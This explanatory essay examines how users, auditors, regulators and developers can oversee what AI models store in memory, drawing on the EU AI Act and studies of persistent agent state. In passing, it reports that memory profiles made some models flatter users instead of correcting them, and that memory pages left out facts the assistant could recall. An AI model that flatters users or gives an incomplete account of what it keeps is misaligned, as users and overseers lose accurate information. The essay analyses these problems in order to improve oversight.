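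Users also know which true facts are sensitive. Xu and colleagues drew up 15 categories of information that people wanted forgotten, based on 179 incidents in their survey. Some, such as health and religion, are familiar from privacy law, but others are not, such as a poor opinion of oneself or tensions with friends. Context matters too. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for a new job while still employed.

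Written memory entries suit user oversight because a user can judge a sentence in seconds, whereas nobody can simply read a fact about her from a model's weights. If the system overwrites the old text, her correction can take effect in her next chat without retraining. She can also check and correct entries without another person reading about her private life.

### What one user can't see

Memory entries that look harmless one at a time can reveal a lot together. Garimella gives the example of a user who is from Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. Together, these facts might identify him. Among 577 users with at least three memories, a language model rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk, though these percentages are rough because they come from a quick first analysis. A user who checks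 whether each entry is true could easily approve all of them.

She also can't be relied on to protect other people. Garimella found that 5.8% of memories contained identifying details about someone other than the user, such as a child, former partner or colleague. The people described can't open the page. If an entry recorded that the woman's manager was having cancer treatment, she might keep it because it was accurate and useful.

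Some problems are visible only across many accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without any personal context. When asked for companies the user might like, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers without personal context and 35% of answers in people's accounts. Some of this difference could come from location and custom instructions rather than memory. Each participant saw only one set of answers. If an assistant suggested lower-paid jobs to everyone whose memory mentioned depression, the advice would seem reasonable to each of them, and only a comparison between users would reveal the pattern.

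Users may also like an effect of memory that ought to be corrected. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made some models much less likely to tell people they were in the wrong, and plenty of people would enjoy that. Few would delete an entry such as "User is an unusually clear thinker." Nobody seems to have tested whether users keep flattering entries, so this remains only a plausible worry.

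The memory page is the company's own account of what it stores. In outside tests, the page has left out facts the assistant could recall, and users have no independent copy to compare it with.

### Who else can check?

Other people can fill some of these gaps, though each sees and controls something different.

| | What they can see | What they can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her memory page, her chats and sometimes the sources behind an answer | Her own entries, chats and settings | She sees one account, through the company's display |
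| Workplace administrator | Memory settings and, in some products, exported entries | Whether members can use memory | The employer's interests may conflict with the employee's |
| Outside auditor | Donated data and the answers given to test accounts | Nothing directly | Auditors rarely see the stored records or the text the model receives |
| Regulator | Records it has the legal power to demand | It can order changes or deletion and impose fines | It investigates few cases, often after the harm |
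| The assistant's developer | Stored records, logs and the text the model receives | The design, for every user | It is checking its own product and can't tell whether a personal fact is true |

Administrators are the least suitable people to act for the user. An employer has good reasons to control what an assistant remembers about the company's clients, but an employee probably wouldn't want her employer to check whether an entry saying she has depression is accurate.

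Outside auditors have found most of the known problems with memory pages, but they depend on patient volunteers. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started Wang and colleagues' survey finished it. Wang and colleagues want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and explain how personalisation works. Auditors could then test many kinds of user without collecting anyone's private chats.

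The different overseers are most useful together. The woman might notice that her career advice has become timid and report it, but she couldn't take the next steps from her settings page. An auditor could compare matched test accounts, with and without an entry about depression, to see whether this happens to others. A regulator could then demand the internal records, and the developer could change how the assistant uses health information.

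### The AI Act's standard for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act offers a useful yardstick. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
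- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

This article doesn't cover most personal assistants. It covers AI used for certain purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that helps the woman prepare for an interview wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but a system an employer uses to rank her application would.

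The duties also don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Of the items on this list, memory controls best support interruption, since a user can turn memory off or open a chat that doesn't use it. She can also disregard any advice she gets. The controls are weaker on understanding and interpretation, because the page may be incomplete and the effect of an entry is hard to predict. They do little to warn her against relying on the assistant too much. She can reverse a change to an entry, but she can't unsend an email.

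The Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A consumer has authority over her own entries, but nobody has trained her, and she may be tired or unwell when something goes wrong. A company that held its assistant to the standard of Article 14 would therefore need to do much more than provide a page where users can delete entries.

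### Editing memory and governing everything else

Even a perfect memory page would cover only part of what an assistant keeps. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes memory from persistent state, which is everything an agent carries forward that can shape what it does later. Persistent state includes memories, unfinished tasks, permissions, stored logins, commitments to other people and conditions that make the agent act without a new request.

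Suppose that in May the woman allowed her assistant to apply for part-time jobs every Monday. In September she deletes the memory "User wants less stressful work". Her permission, the login for the job site and the weekly schedule are stored elsewhere, so the deletion doesn't stop the assistant from sending more applications the following Monday.

The survey describes each stored item by six properties. The table applies them to this arrangement.

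| Property | What it asks | The Monday applications |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What allows the item to influence an action? | The permission she gave in May |
| Scope | Who may use it, for which tasks and when? | Part-time jobs on one site, every week |
| Mutability | Can it change or expire? | She can cancel it, but it has no end date |
| Provenance | What produced it, and when? | A chat in May that drew on a note from March |
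| Recoverability | Can the system undo it and its results? | It can delete drafts, but not applications already sent |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A commitment to act |

A memory page typically shows what an entry contains and lets the user change it, but it helps her much less with the other properties. Research has a similar bias. In their survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni, Liu and Zhang found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing, recovering or giving it up. They describe the collection as a map of the field rather than a full census, and the number of papers on a subject is only indirect evidence about commercial products.

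Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, looks like the most useful of the missing controls. It would help users spot planted entries, and it would let the system delete summaries written from a message the user wants forgotten. ChatGPT partly provides this by listing sources for some answers, but it doesn't show the origin of every entry. Provenance can also weaken privacy, because a label such as "from the chat about depression" repeats the sensitive fact. The system therefore has to delete the label too.

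A permission history would list what the user had allowed, when she allowed it and what the assistant had done as a result. The survey warns that a stored login can keep giving an agent access long after the user meant it to end. A history would let her find such logins, but only if she looked, and the evidence on memory pages suggests that many people wouldn't. Permissions that expire unless renewed would also protect people who never open the settings.

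Reversing actions is the hardest of the three, and the survey calls rollback the rarest capability. An assistant can remove a calendar entry, but if it withdraws a job application, the employer may already have read it. Rollback can also give attackers a new target, because someone who gained control of it might restore a permission that the user had cancelled.

Asking for approval beforehand is more practical for actions that can't be undone. The assistant could show her Monday's applications on Sunday and send only those she approves. It would have to limit these requests to serious steps, because people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading what they confirm.
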